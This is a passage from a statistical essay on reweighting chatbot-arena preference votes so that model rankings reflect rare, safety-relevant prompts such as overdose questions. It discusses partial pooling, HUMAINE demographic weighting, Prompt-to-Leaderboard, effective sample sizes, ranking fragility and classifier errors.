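No published work appears to reweight arena votes to a safety-relevant mix of prompts, although a limited search of papers since mid-2025 can't rule it out. The closest work on Arena data is the stress test by Aiyer and Shao, who did not choose their mix to represent dangerous or high-stakes questions.

*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of how well models build interactive data dashboards, is a smaller example. It ranks eight models using 3,325 preferences from an AI judge, rather than users, on 120 tasks. When the researchers gave every topic equal weight, only DeepSeek and Gemini, whose confidence intervals already overlapped, swapped places. Leaving out one topic at a time moved no model by more than two places. Rankings may be less stable across more varied prompts, because writing a poem and answering a question about an overdose call on more different skills than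 building a sales dashboard and a health dashboard.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is closer in subject because it uses DICES, a dataset of people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations. It simulates a target population that differs from the data in both its raters and its content. Changing the content moved the target further from the original data than changing the raters did. This suggests that evaluators should correct the prompt mix even when they know nothing about the voters. But DICES raters judged safety, whereas arena users vote for the answer they prefer.

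## Can a statistical model fill in for categories with few votes?

A national poll of 1,500 Americans will probably include only two or three people from Wyoming. If the pollster needs an estimate for Wyoming, giving those few answers more weight only magnifies the noise in them. Multilevel regression and post-stratification addresses this problem in two steps. A statistical model first stabilizes the estimates for small groups by using data from larger ones, and the pollster then averages the estimates for all groups, weighting each by its share of the population.

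An evaluator with 20 votes on overdose questions and millions on everything else could try the same approach. The result would depend heavily on which other prompts the model uses and what information it takes from them.

### How pollsters estimate small groups

Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, applied the method to US pre-election polls. Their regression estimated support in every combination of state and demographic group at once, so they could use far more categories than classical methods could handle. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied the method to polls from 1988 and 1992 and compared its estimates with each state's election results.

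Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, tested the method on a much less promising sample. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people on the Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won the election.

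Wang and colleagues divided the electorate by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This gave them 176,256 cells, or about one for every two respondents, so many cells must have been empty. Instead of averaging the answers in each cell, they built its estimate from separate effects. In simplified form:

log-odds of supporting Obama = baseline + state effect + age effect + sex effect + …

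The model's estimate for an older woman in Wyoming is based on the poll's data about Wyoming, older people and women, even if no respondent is all three. The model also pulls each effect towards zero, more strongly when the effect is based on few respondents. Wang and colleagues then averaged the cell estimates, weighting each by the cell's share of the 2008 electorate in exit polls. On the day before the election, their national estimate was 0.6 percentage points off the result. The average error across the 50 states and Washington, DC, was 2.5 points.

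The Xbox poll had two advantages that an arena may lack. Even its underrepresented groups were large, since the 7% of the sample who were women came to about 24,000 people. Researchers could also check the adjusted estimates against the election result, but nobody has a true ranking of models on overdose questions to check an estimate against.

### The same method for prompts

For an arena, the cells would be kinds of prompt instead of kinds of voter. An evaluator could write the strength of model m in category c as

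s_m(c) = θ_m + u_m(topic) + u_m(language) + u_m(risk)

where θ_m is the model's overall strength and each u is an adjustment for one trait of the prompt. The evaluator would fit all of these to the votes together, turn the strengths into win rates in each category, and average the win rates by the target shares.

A statistical model works best for new combinations of familiar prompt traits. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points overall, medical prompts lower that lead by 60 points, and Polish prompts raise it by 20. The statistical model then estimates that A trails by 30 points on Polish medical prompts, even if nobody has voted on one. The estimate will be wrong if A has a problem specific to the combination, for example if it is good at medicine and at Polish but confuses Polish drug names.

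An overdose question is different because the trait itself is rare. The statistical model's estimate therefore depends on how much weight it gives to a handful of votes.

### Twenty votes against the general ranking

The adjustment for small samples is called partial pooling. It is a compromise between treating a category as entirely separate and treating it as the same as all the others. For two models of similar strength, the estimate is approximately

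estimated lead = (n × lead in the category's own votes + k × expected lead)/(n + k)

where n is the number of votes in the category. The expected lead comes from the rest of the data, and k is the number of votes that this expectation is worth.

Suppose AI models A and B are tied in the general ranking, but A trails B by 100 points in the 20 votes on overdose questions. If the statistical model gives the general tie as much weight as 200 votes, it estimates the gap on overdose questions as (20 × −100 + 200 × 0)/220, which puts A about 9 points behind.

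| Votes in the category | Weight on those votes | Estimated deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 9 points |
| 200 | 50% | 50 points |
| 2,000 | 91% | 91 points |

If A leads by 15 points in the general ranking, the estimate from 20 votes puts A about 5 points ahead. A safety category with few votes therefore ends up with almost the same ranking as the general one, and readers of a column headed "overdose questions" may not realise that nine-tenths of it comes from votes on cover letters and code.

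Shrinking the deficit this much is statistically reasonable. Twenty votes alone have a margin of error of about ±150 points, so a 100-point deficit could easily be due to chance. Pooling reduces that margin to about ±46 points, but most of that precision comes from an assumption about how much categories differ.

Choosing k means assuming a value for τ, the typical distance between a pair's lead in a category and its lead overall. The noise in one vote between evenly matched models has a standard deviation of about 347 points, and k is the square of 347/τ. A k of 200 corresponds to a τ of about 25 points. If τ were 100 points, k would be only 12, and the same 20 votes would leave A 62 points behind.

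A multilevel model estimates τ from how much the categories with plenty of votes differ, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess it. But those categories are mostly ordinary ones, such as coding, maths and creative writing. If models differ more in how they handle dangerous questions than in how they handle ordinary ones, a τ learned from ordinary prompts will be too small, and the multilevel model will pull its estimates for the dangerous category too close to the average. Opus 4.5's lead over Grok 4.1 changed by 110 points between general and expert prompts, which would be very surprising if τ were 25. A separate τ for dangerous categories would be better in principle, but an evaluator with two or three such categories has very little to estimate it from.

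The estimate also depends on which categories the statistical model borrows from. If the evaluator files overdose questions under medicine, and A trails by 70 points on medical prompts, the estimate from the same 20 votes is a deficit of 73 points instead of 9. That is probably a better guess, since both kinds of question require medical knowledge. Requests for phishing messages are harder to categorize. If the evaluator files them under business writing, the estimated ranking would favor models that write persuasive emails, although the evaluator may want to know which models decline these requests.

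Benchmark scores can also supply the expectation. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) describes a rating system that uses them this way and reports that it can cut the cost of human evaluation by up to 77% for a new task and up to 59% for a new model. For high-stakes prompts, a test graded by doctors might be a better starting point than Arena's general ranking, provided the test and the votes measure roughly the same thing.

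### HUMAINE: census weights for voters

HUMAINE, a project of the research recruitment company Prolific, is the fullest use of the polling method on language models. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They set quotas for 22 demographic groups, each defined by country plus age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

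Prolific paid participants £9 an hour. Each chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant judged which model did better on the task, on communication style, on smoothness of interaction, and on trust, ethics and safety. They also judged which was better overall. Participants chose a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when judging which was better overall.

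Even with quotas, the data were thin for some purposes. Each demographic group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, but 28 models form 378 pairs, which leaves five to seven comparisons per pair in each group. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted all the groups together. For a given voter, model A's advantage over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here θ is a model's strength among voters in general, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The division by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The chance that the voter picks A is then

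P(A wins) = exp(η)/(exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

where a larger ν makes ties more common.

Before using any votes, the statistical model sets the typical adjustment at roughly 17 points on Arena's scale, and larger adjustments need evidence from the votes. To produce the final ranking, Petrova and colleagues averaged each AI model's adjustments, weighted by census shares, and added the result to its general strength. Because the adjustments add up, the researchers needed only the population's totals for age, ethnicity and politics, not the number of people in every combination. The procedure averages strengths rather than win rates, but the two should give similar rankings when the adjustments are this small.

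*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzed each group separately, without this kind of pooling, using a later release of HUMAINE votes that covered 33 models. To have enough connected comparisons in every group, it kept only 15 of the models, and it still had to smooth the results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE's weighted ranking, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Voters disagreed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A site whose visitors are mostly young could therefore recommend a model that older patients like much less.

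HUMAINE reweights people but not prompts. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, or about four times its share of the topic labels on compar:IA. The 12.9% reflects what paid participants chose to discuss, and the census weights have no target for topics. The age finding may also partly reflect differences in prompts. The model has no term for topic, so if older people ask more about health and younger people more about technology, a difference between topics will look like a difference between ages.

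The method could also adjust for topic. The health conversations include about 3,000 comparisons, more than any single demographic group supplied, so Prolific could probably estimate a ranking for health about as well as it estimates one for older Americans. Only a small part of those 3,000 would concern drug doses, so a ranking for that topic would have the same problem as the 20 votes.

### Does it matter who votes?

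The same team seems to play down demographics in a 2026 follow-up, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. It covers 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, collected through June 2026, and reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge.

Prolific examined how each person's separate judgements fitted together. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the judgements favoured the same model. In another 41%, one or two qualities decided the vote while the others tied. In the remaining 17%, the voter chose a model despite rating it worse on at least one quality. People were 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat their pattern with different models and topics. These patterns had almost no connection to demographic group.

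This is compatible with the earlier result on age, because how people decide differs from which model they pick. Prolific's evidence for the 1% figure also relies partly on how much people wrote in optional comments, which measures judgement indirectly.

A trait that has little effect on individual votes can still change a ranking. Suppose 52% of older users and 48% of younger ones prefer A to B. Age then explains less than 0.2% of the variation in votes and is nearly useless for predicting any one person's choice. Yet on Arena's rating scale, A leads by 14 points among older users and trails by 14 among younger ones. That 28-point difference is most of the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's list in November 2026. Prolific makes the same argument about countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while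 Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models do better in Britain.

Judging style seems to matter more than demographics. For some pairs of models, the win rate differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. Part of that difference arises because Prolific infers style from the same ratings that contain the vote. An evaluator also can't post-stratify by style, because no census records how many hospital patients, for example, base their choice on a single quality. Prolific is now giving participants psychological questionnaires, hoping to find traits it can measure before they vote.

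For a safety-relevant ranking, I would correct for voters' age where the data allow it but spend more effort on the prompts. Census weights in HUMAINE correct for differences of a few ranking places between groups of voters, but they don't help when only one arena question in a thousand concerns a drug dose.

### A ranking for every prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a system by Frick and colleagues, predicts a ranking from the text of a prompt, without using categories. They took a language model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a Bradley–Terry strength for each of 130 competing models on the given prompt z.

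Training used up to 1.5 million Arena votes and adjusted the system to give the observed votes the highest possible probability. The training data included the prompt, the names of the two models and the vote, but not the models' answers. If Claude tends to win on requests to fix code, the system learns to raise Claude's number whenever a prompt looks like such a request.

To rank models for a target mix Q, the evaluator supplies a sample of prompts from it. The system predicts p_AB(z), the chance that A beats B, for every pair and every prompt. The evaluator then finds one set of strengths t that maximises the average, over pairs and over prompts in Q, of

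p_AB(z) ln P_AB(t) + (1 − p_AB(z)) ln(1 − P_AB(t))

where P_AB(t) is the Bradley–Terry probability from the strengths t. This is the likelihood that Arena uses, with predicted win rates in place of votes.

Suppose a hospital supplies three prompts, and the system predicts that A leads B by 100 points on writing a cover letter, trails by 20 on how to store insulin, and trails by 150 on an insulin dose. A's predicted win rates are 64%, 47% and 30%, which average 47% and put A about 21 points behind for this mix. The hospital's prompts don't need any votes, and no one has to decide whether insulin storage counts as high-stakes unless the hospital wants to give some prompts extra weight.

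The network still does partial pooling internally. It predicts similar model strengths for prompts it represents similarly, so its predictions for a rare prompt draw on votes from the prompts it treats as similar. Unlike with k, an evaluator can't read off how many votes this added information is worth, and the predicted strengths have no margin of error.

One version of the system also uses votes that reject both answers. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a strength of zero, so that the chance of a "both bad" vote on two models with strengths s_A and s_B is

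1/(1 + exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Users would reject both answers about 6% of the time when two models each have a strength of 2, and a third of the time when each has a strength of 0. The strengths then give some indication of whether users find the answers acceptable at all, which an ordinary Arena score doesn't. This would be useful for high-stakes prompts, where the best of several models may still not be good enough. However, users can only reject the mistakes they notice.

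### What the tests of Prompt-to-Leaderboard cover

Frick and colleagues first tested the system's predictions on 41,507 votes kept out of training. The system predicted these votes much better than the general ranking did. Its improvement over the general ranking was several times the general ranking's improvement over a coin flip, which is good evidence that the prompt helps predict which model will win.

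They then tested whether the system could reproduce the ranking for a category, using Chinese prompts and maths prompts. For each, they fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking to held-out votes and compared its win rates with those from the system's averaged predictions. With 100 to 250 prompts, the predictions matched the held-out win rates about as closely as an ordinary ranking fitted to the category's training votes did. The win rates still differed by about 0.025 for Chinese and 0.015 for maths, on a scale where 1 is a certain win, partly because of noise in the held-out votes.

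The user supplies the 100 to 250 prompts after the system has learned from 1.5 million votes. Both categories, maths and Chinese, were common in those votes. Maths made up about 7% of Arena's prompts in 2025, and Chinese made up between 6% and 16% at different times, so each probably contributed roughly 100,000 votes. If overdose questions made up 0.05% of the prompts, they would contribute 750 votes, or fewer than one for every ten pairs of models. The training and test votes also came from the same distribution. Frick and colleagues didn't test a safety-relevant mix, so their results don't show that 250 prompts about overdoses would give a reliable ranking.

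A third test used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers in areas such as maths, coding and reasoning. For each question, the system chose the model it predicted would do best, and Frick and colleagues scored that model's answer. The largest version of the system scored 59.3%, while always using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 59.2%.

Frick and colleagues present this as evidence that the system generalises to unfamiliar prompts, but I think the evidence is weak. A tenth of a percentage point is about one question in a thousand, and all five smaller versions scored below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison. The test shows that a system trained on votes can find a strong model for questions with right answers, since most of the other models scored below 54%. But a system that had learned only to choose Claude for difficult questions would have done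 just as well. The test also evaluates only the top-ranked model, while a hospital may need to know how the second and tenth compare.

*LLM Router* (2026) reports a harder test of similar systems, called routers, which send each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well. On new subject categories from an exam already in its training data, the main router's accuracy fell by only 0.74 percentage points. The researchers then removed all of HLE, a set of research-level questions, from the training data. The router scored 32.9% on HLE, compared with 44.3% for a version trained with those questions included. A competing design dropped from 50.0% to 32.9%.

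These routers were trained on graded answers rather than votes, so the size of the drop may not carry over to Arena, though the pattern probably does. A new medical topic may be similar enough to the medical prompts in the training data, but a nurse's question with a full patient chart attached may be unlike anything in it.

An evaluator could run a more relevant check on Arena's own votes by hiding nearly all the medical votes, training the system on the rest, and comparing its predicted medical ranking with the one from the hidden votes. Repeating this with 20, 200 and 2,000 medical votes left in would show how many the system needs. Even if the system predicted the medical ranking well, it might not do the same for overdoses, but a poor prediction would be a clear warning.

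### From ranking prompts to routing them

So far, per-prompt prediction has mainly been used for routing. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered their routers in Arena as if they were ordinary models. The best router scored 1,389 points, 25 more than the strongest model it could choose from. The routers avoided using models on the kinds of prompt they handled poorly, and the lead over the best single model grew to 51 points when Frick and colleagues compared each competitor's score in its worst category.

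Arena now offers its own router, Max. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, the router draws on more than 5 million votes, and a test version ranked first overall with 1,500 points. Frick and another researcher explained Max in a session described in Arena's *March 2026* (2026). In October 2026, Arena released a version for agentic tasks and said it matched the leading models at 37% lower cost.

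These results show that the predictions are useful on Arena's usual mix of prompts, but they provide almost no evidence about how good the predictions are on rare prompts. If overdose questions made up 0.05% of battles, a router that lost all of them instead of winning half would score less than a fifth of a point lower overall.

### Modelling what users like

A third approach comes from economics. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, treats models as competing products and asks which features users value, much as an economist might estimate what car buyers will give up for better mileage. In this draft paper, the value that a user gets from an answer is

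value = (tastes × features of the answer) + (tastes × features of the model) + the model's remaining quality + chance

The features include an answer's length, tone, reading difficulty and use of tables, as well as the model's benchmark scores and whether it reasons before answering. Tastes for these features vary by user and by prompt. Caoui converts each prompt's text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then condenses these into three, chosen to explain as much as possible about users' preferences.

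Caoui used two public releases of Arena data, from summer 2024 and from April to July 2025, and estimated the statistical model on English-language battles. For every kind of prompt, users favoured AI models that scored high on knowledge tests. They also favoured models with high coding scores for code and maths, but preferred models with lower coding scores for many writing and information requests. They liked tables when they wanted information or advice. They liked complicated language in technical answers but disliked it in most practical guidance.

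How much people valued a model's abilities varied more between prompts than between people, while their preferences for formatting, readability and tone varied more between people. This suggests that an evaluator who wants to know which model's knowledge suits a hospital should start with the mix of prompts, and should consider the mix of voters mainly because voters prefer different styles.

To measure how much consumers gained from better models, Caoui also applies the estimates to a different prompt mix, which few others have done with Arena data. Caoui draws prompts to match the topic shares that Chatterji and colleagues found on ChatGPT. Practical guidance makes up about 15% of the English battles and 32% of the new mix, while coding falls from 13.5% to 5%. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the estimated benefit per user rose by 38% if people pick the best model for every prompt, and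 by 54% if they stay with one company.

The same calculation could produce a ranking for a hospital's mix of prompts and would show why each model ranks where it does. If a model led on medical prompts mainly because it used tables and a cheerful tone, the hospital could discount that part of its lead. Assuming that people choose a model for each prompt, Caoui's figures attribute 44% of the gains in practical guidance to changes in style and presentation, compared with 29% in coding.

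Matching the topic shares doesn't change the mix of prompts within each topic, though. Caoui draws the practical-guidance prompts from those that Arena users wrote, so questions about overdoses stay as rare within that topic as before. Three numbers per prompt may also be too few to distinguish dangerous questions from others, because a distinction that affects very few votes does little to explain what users reward.

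The statistical model also doesn't measure whether a particular answer is correct. It uses benchmark scores and each AI model's average quality as proxies for accuracy. If an AI model with excellent scores recommended a dangerous dose for a child in a clear, friendly table, the statistical model would predict that users would like the answer.

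## What are the limits when safety-relevant prompts are rare or missing?

Arena publishes rankings for medicine and law, where some prompts are high-stakes, but none for harmful requests. An evaluator who wants to give high-stakes prompts or harmful requests more weight must first find the relevant votes, and there may be only a few hundred or none.

### What Arena's categories cover

LMArena sorts Arena prompts into 23 occupational fields adapted from the US government's standard list of occupations. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each prompt to one field, several or none. Only eight of the largest fields have rankings, and "Community and Social Service", which might include questions from people in crisis, is not one of them. LMArena dropped a military field because it found too few military prompts.

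No published label within medicine separates a question about a drug dose from an essay on the history of surgery. An evaluator could add one, but each subdivision would leave fewer votes, because a category ranking uses only that category's conversations, as LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains.

Arena doesn't have even a broad category for harmful requests. The Alignment Index, the only safety ranking in its November 2026 menu, is not a substitute, because a model that wrote phishing messages whenever a user asked could still do well on it.

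The share of prompts that moderation tools flag is a poor substitute for the share that are safety-relevant. Chiang and colleagues' figure of 3% dates from early 2024, when OpenAI's filter covered sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content but had no category for fraud or hacking. It would have flagged many prompts that aren't harmful requests and missed the phishing message. If the same rate held for the 140,000 conversations LMArena released in 2025, about 4,200 would be flagged, and someone would have to read them to find out how many were relevant.

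Arena's rules also discourage many safety-relevant prompts. The *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) prohibits fraudulent or deceptive content, malicious code, and anything that facilitates violence or self-harm. It also prohibits personal medical and financial information, so a nurse who pasted in a patient's chart would break the rules even with a legitimate question. Users must be at least 18 or old enough to sign a contract, which excludes most teenagers.

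People don't always follow such terms, and Arena reserves the right to screen prompts but doesn't promise to do so. But Arena also advises users to leave sensitive information out of their conversations, and it runs tools to remove personal and sensitive details before sharing data with outsiders. The released prompts may therefore lack a patient's weight or kidney function, which could determine whether a dose is safe.

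### How many votes a rare category gets

Prompts about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of the prompts on Arena. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which means collecting around a million votes in total. Signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. If a category were that rare on Arena, getting 3,000 to 5,000 votes in it would require 6 to 10 million votes in total. Arena's text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, three and a half years after the site opened.

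Even 5,000 votes is a modest number for a long list of models. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents of known strength, the margin of error on its score is roughly

margin = 681 points/√(number of battles)

If a category makes up 0.3% of a million votes, it has 3,000 votes. Each vote involves two models, so 100 models would average 60 battles each. The margin of error is then 681/√60, or about ±88 points. Only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's overall list in November 2026, so a ranking this imprecise could hardly order the leading models.

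Arena's smaller rankings have the same problem. One of them had 52,096 votes and 178 models on 21 December 2025. The model in seventh place had 139 votes, and Arena gave it a margin of ±51 points and a possible rank anywhere from 1 to 49. The formula gives a slightly larger margin, ±58, perhaps because ties vary less than wins and losses.

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many votes. To reduce it from ±88 points to ±10, each of the 100 models would need about 4,600 battles, or 232,000 votes in the category across all models. With 0.3% of prompts in the category, Arena would have to collect 77 million votes overall, nearly as many as it had collected across all its leaderboards, including image and video, by mid-2026.

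### What large weights cost

Survey statisticians measure the precision lost to unequal weights with a formula from Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights)

With equal weights, the formula returns the actual number of votes. Unequal weights lower it, because squaring makes the largest weights dominate the denominator.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 votes concern drug doses, and a hospital wants them to make up 50% of the total weight. Each of the 1,000 dose votes gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 99,000 gets about 0.505. The weights add up to 100,000, and their squares add up to about 2,525,000. The effective sample size is therefore 100,000²/2,525,000, or about 3,960 votes, and the margin of error is about five times as wide as it would be without reweighting.

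The table repeats the calculation for other categories, raising each to half the total. The last column assumes that all 100,000 votes compare the same two closely matched models.

| Collected share | Votes in the category | Weight | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5 | 36,000 | ±4 points |
| 5% | 5,000 | 10 | 19,000 | ±5 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 3,960 | ±11 points |
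| 0.3% | 300 | 167 | 1,196 | ±20 points |
| 0.05% | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | ±48 points |

With 100 models instead of two, 3,960 effective votes come to only 79 battles per model, and the margin grows to about ±77 points. If the hospital wanted dose questions to count for 20% instead of 50%, the 100,000 votes would be worth much more, about 21,500 effective votes.

LMArena ran into this problem when it looked for the best all-round model in November 2025. It reweighted its votes so that each occupational field counted equally, but used only the eight largest fields, to avoid "a blowup in variance due to upweighting small categories". Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,450 ± 5 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking at 1,445 ± 7. Most of the intervals were still narrow, because each field had plenty of votes and carried only an eighth of the weight. The exception among the top 30 was Claude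 Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, a recent model, at ±33. A ranking that gave half its weight to overdose questions would be far less precise.

### When a few votes decide the order

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the order of models in a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

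Huang and colleagues used a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote affected the gap between two models, because testing every possible pair of votes would have meant refitting the ranking 1.65 billion times. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to check whether the order changed. This method can miss a fragile ranking, but refitting confirmed every reversal they report.

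In the two deciding votes, both upsets, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote's pull on the scores is its weight multiplied by the difference between the result and the predicted probability. At a weight of 1, a loss has a pull of 0.5 in an even match and 0.97 in a match the model is predicted to win 97% of the time.

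An importance weight multiplies this pull, so in the hospital's ranking a single upset on a dose question would count as much as 50 ordinary ones. Suppose A has 50.6% of the weighted votes against B, a lead of about 4 points. Putting B ahead would require removing 1,201 of A's wins if every vote had a weight of 1, but only 25 of A's wins on dose questions if each dose vote had a weight of 50. One user could have cast all 25 in a single long session. For the same reason, a heavily weighted category is an easier target for anyone who casts dishonest votes to manipulate a ranking.

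The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Losing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The top two models were also closely matched versions of GPT-4, so a careful reader would have treated them as tied. But even when ranks took confidence intervals into account, in some of the arenas they tested, the sole leader was no longer alone in first place after they removed a small fraction of the votes.

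Of the language model rankings Huang and colleagues studied, MT-bench's was the most robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. They suggest this is because MT-bench used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, which would be a good reason to recruit experts. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top two may have been further apart in score. The study found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close.

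Their check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, and their formula already includes a weight for each vote. Anyone could therefore run the check before publishing a reweighted ranking and read the votes that decide the order. If first place depends on how three people judged the answers to one overdose question, a doctor can check whether they were right.

### When prompts end up in the wrong category

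These calculations assume that the evaluator knows which prompts belong in the rare category. In practice a classifier has to find them, and even a fairly accurate one can fill a rare category with false alarms.

If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are about drug doses, a classifier that finds 90% of them will correctly flag 900. If it also flags 1% of the other 99,000, that adds 990 false alarms, so only 48% of the flagged prompts are about doses.

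The false-alarm rates implied by LMArena's 2025 tests of its own classifiers are all above 1%. The first two columns of figures below come from LMArena, and the third is calculated from them and LMArena's reported overall accuracy.

| Category and classifier | Share of the category found | Share of labels that are correct | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, old | 89% | 57% | 15% |
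| Instruction following, new | 70% | 89% | 2.0% |
| Hard prompts, new | 60% | 79% | 11% |
| Mathematics, new | 90% | 83% | 2.3% |
| Creative writing, new | 86% | 88% | 1.5% |

Most of these error rates do little harm in categories as large as Arena's, but in a small category they would produce more false alarms than correct flags. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, only 31% of the prompts flagged as dose questions would be about doses. The tests may also overstate the classifiers' accuracy. LMArena counted a label as correct if at least two of four large language models agreed on it, so the figures measure agreement with other AI models, not with people.

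False alarms pull the estimate for a rare category towards the general result. Suppose A wins 40% of battles against B on real dose questions and 55% on everything else. A is then 70 points behind B on real dose questions. Among the flagged prompts in the first example, A would win 48%, so its estimated deficit would be only 15 points. If the flagged group were raised to half of the target mix, real dose questions would still get only about a quarter of the total weight.

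If the evaluator knows what share of the flagged prompts is correct, a formula can undo the mixing:

true win rate = (win rate on flagged prompts − share of false alarms × win rate on false alarms)/share correct

Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles the margin of error. The formula also needs A's win rate on the false alarms, which may differ from its win rate on ordinary prompts. For example, the classifier might wrongly flag a novelist's question about a fatal poison, and A may be unusually good or bad at fiction.

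Having people read the flagged prompts would be better. At one a minute, 1,890 prompts would take about 32 hours, and removing the false alarms would leave 900 real dose questions. The 100 the classifier missed would stay among the everyday prompts, where they would have almost no effect. But if those 100 were the most plainly worded questions, the ranking would underrepresent worried parents and overrepresent people who use medical terms.

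Changing the classifier can also alter a ranking, even when nothing else has changed. LMArena's test results imply that its old classifier labelled about 28% of the test prompts as instruction following, while the new one labelled only 14%. If the target share stayed fixed, halving the collected share would double the weight on every vote in the category.

### When a category has no votes at all

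If nobody has voted on a kind of prompt in the target mix, the overlap condition fails and no weight can make up for the missing votes. But the evaluator can still calculate the best and worst cases.

Suppose a fifth of the hospital's target mix consists of questions that come with a patient's full chart, and no such prompts exist in the arena data. A wins 54% of its battles against B on the other four-fifths. If A would lose every battle over a chart, its overall win rate is

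0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.432

and if it would win every one, the rate is

0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.632

A's true win rate therefore lies between 43.2% and 63.2%. This puts A anywhere from 48 rating points behind B to 94 ahead, so we can't tell which model ranks higher. Collecting more votes on other prompts would not narrow this range.

If the evaluator dropped the missing category and rescaled the remaining shares to 100%, ordinary software would report a win rate of 54% with a narrow confidence interval and no sign of the gap. Rescaling amounts to assuming that A does exactly as well with charts as without them.

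The bounds are more useful when the missing share is small. If A's win rate is 54% on the other prompts, A is certain to rank first as long as less than 7.4% of the target mix is missing. For a long list of models, though, very little of the ranking would be certain. If no model had votes on the missing fifth, one model would be certain to rank above another only if its average win rate on the rest were more than 25 percentage points higher.

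Readers may be willing to rule out the extremes. A stays ahead overall unless it wins fewer than 34% of the battles over charts, at least 20 percentage points below its usual result. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5's win rate against Grok 4.1 rose by about 16 points between general and expert prompts. A 20-point drop would be large but not absurd, particularly if A handles long documents badly. Publishing the 34% threshold would let a doctor who has used both models judge whether A is likely to fall below it.

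Even a few votes on the missing prompts would help more than any assumption. If the hospital collected 100 votes on questions with charts and A won 50 of them, A's win rate on those questions would be about 40% to 60%. Its overall win rate would then be between about 51% and 55%, and the hospital could be fairly confident that A belongs in first place.

### Remedies, from the cheapest to the most expensive

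Merging a rare category with a larger one requires no new votes, but it can bias the estimate. Out of 100,000 votes between models A and B, 50 might concern overdoses and 3,000 medicine in general. The overdose votes alone have a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, compared with ±2 for all the medical votes. If A wins 45% of medical battles but only 30% of those about overdoses, the merged estimate will be precise but 15 points too high for overdoses. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if the evaluator expects the two win rates to differ by less than the noise it removes. Partial pooling also reduces noise at the risk of bias, but it moves the rare category's estimate only part of the way toward the larger one's. Neither method should combine harmful requests with high-stakes prompts, because a ranking has to treat them differently.

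Capping the weights takes equally little work. In the example where dose questions rise from 1% to 50%, the evaluator might cap all weights at 10, which would lower the weight on dose questions from 50. The effective sample size would rise from 3,960 to about 28,700, but dose questions would make up only 17% of the weighted total. The cap also limits how much a single vote can change the order. Like softened weights, though, a cap produces a ranking for a mix of prompts the hospital didn't ask for.

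Collecting targeted votes costs money, but it addresses the shortage directly. The cheapest way to do it is to compare fewer models. If 1,000 new votes on overdose questions are spread over 100 models, each model gets 20 battles and a margin of about ±152 points. The same votes give a margin of ±34 with five finalists and ±22 with two. A hospital could use the general ranking to choose its finalists and spend its whole budget on them, though it might overlook a model that is mediocre in general and excellent on overdose questions.

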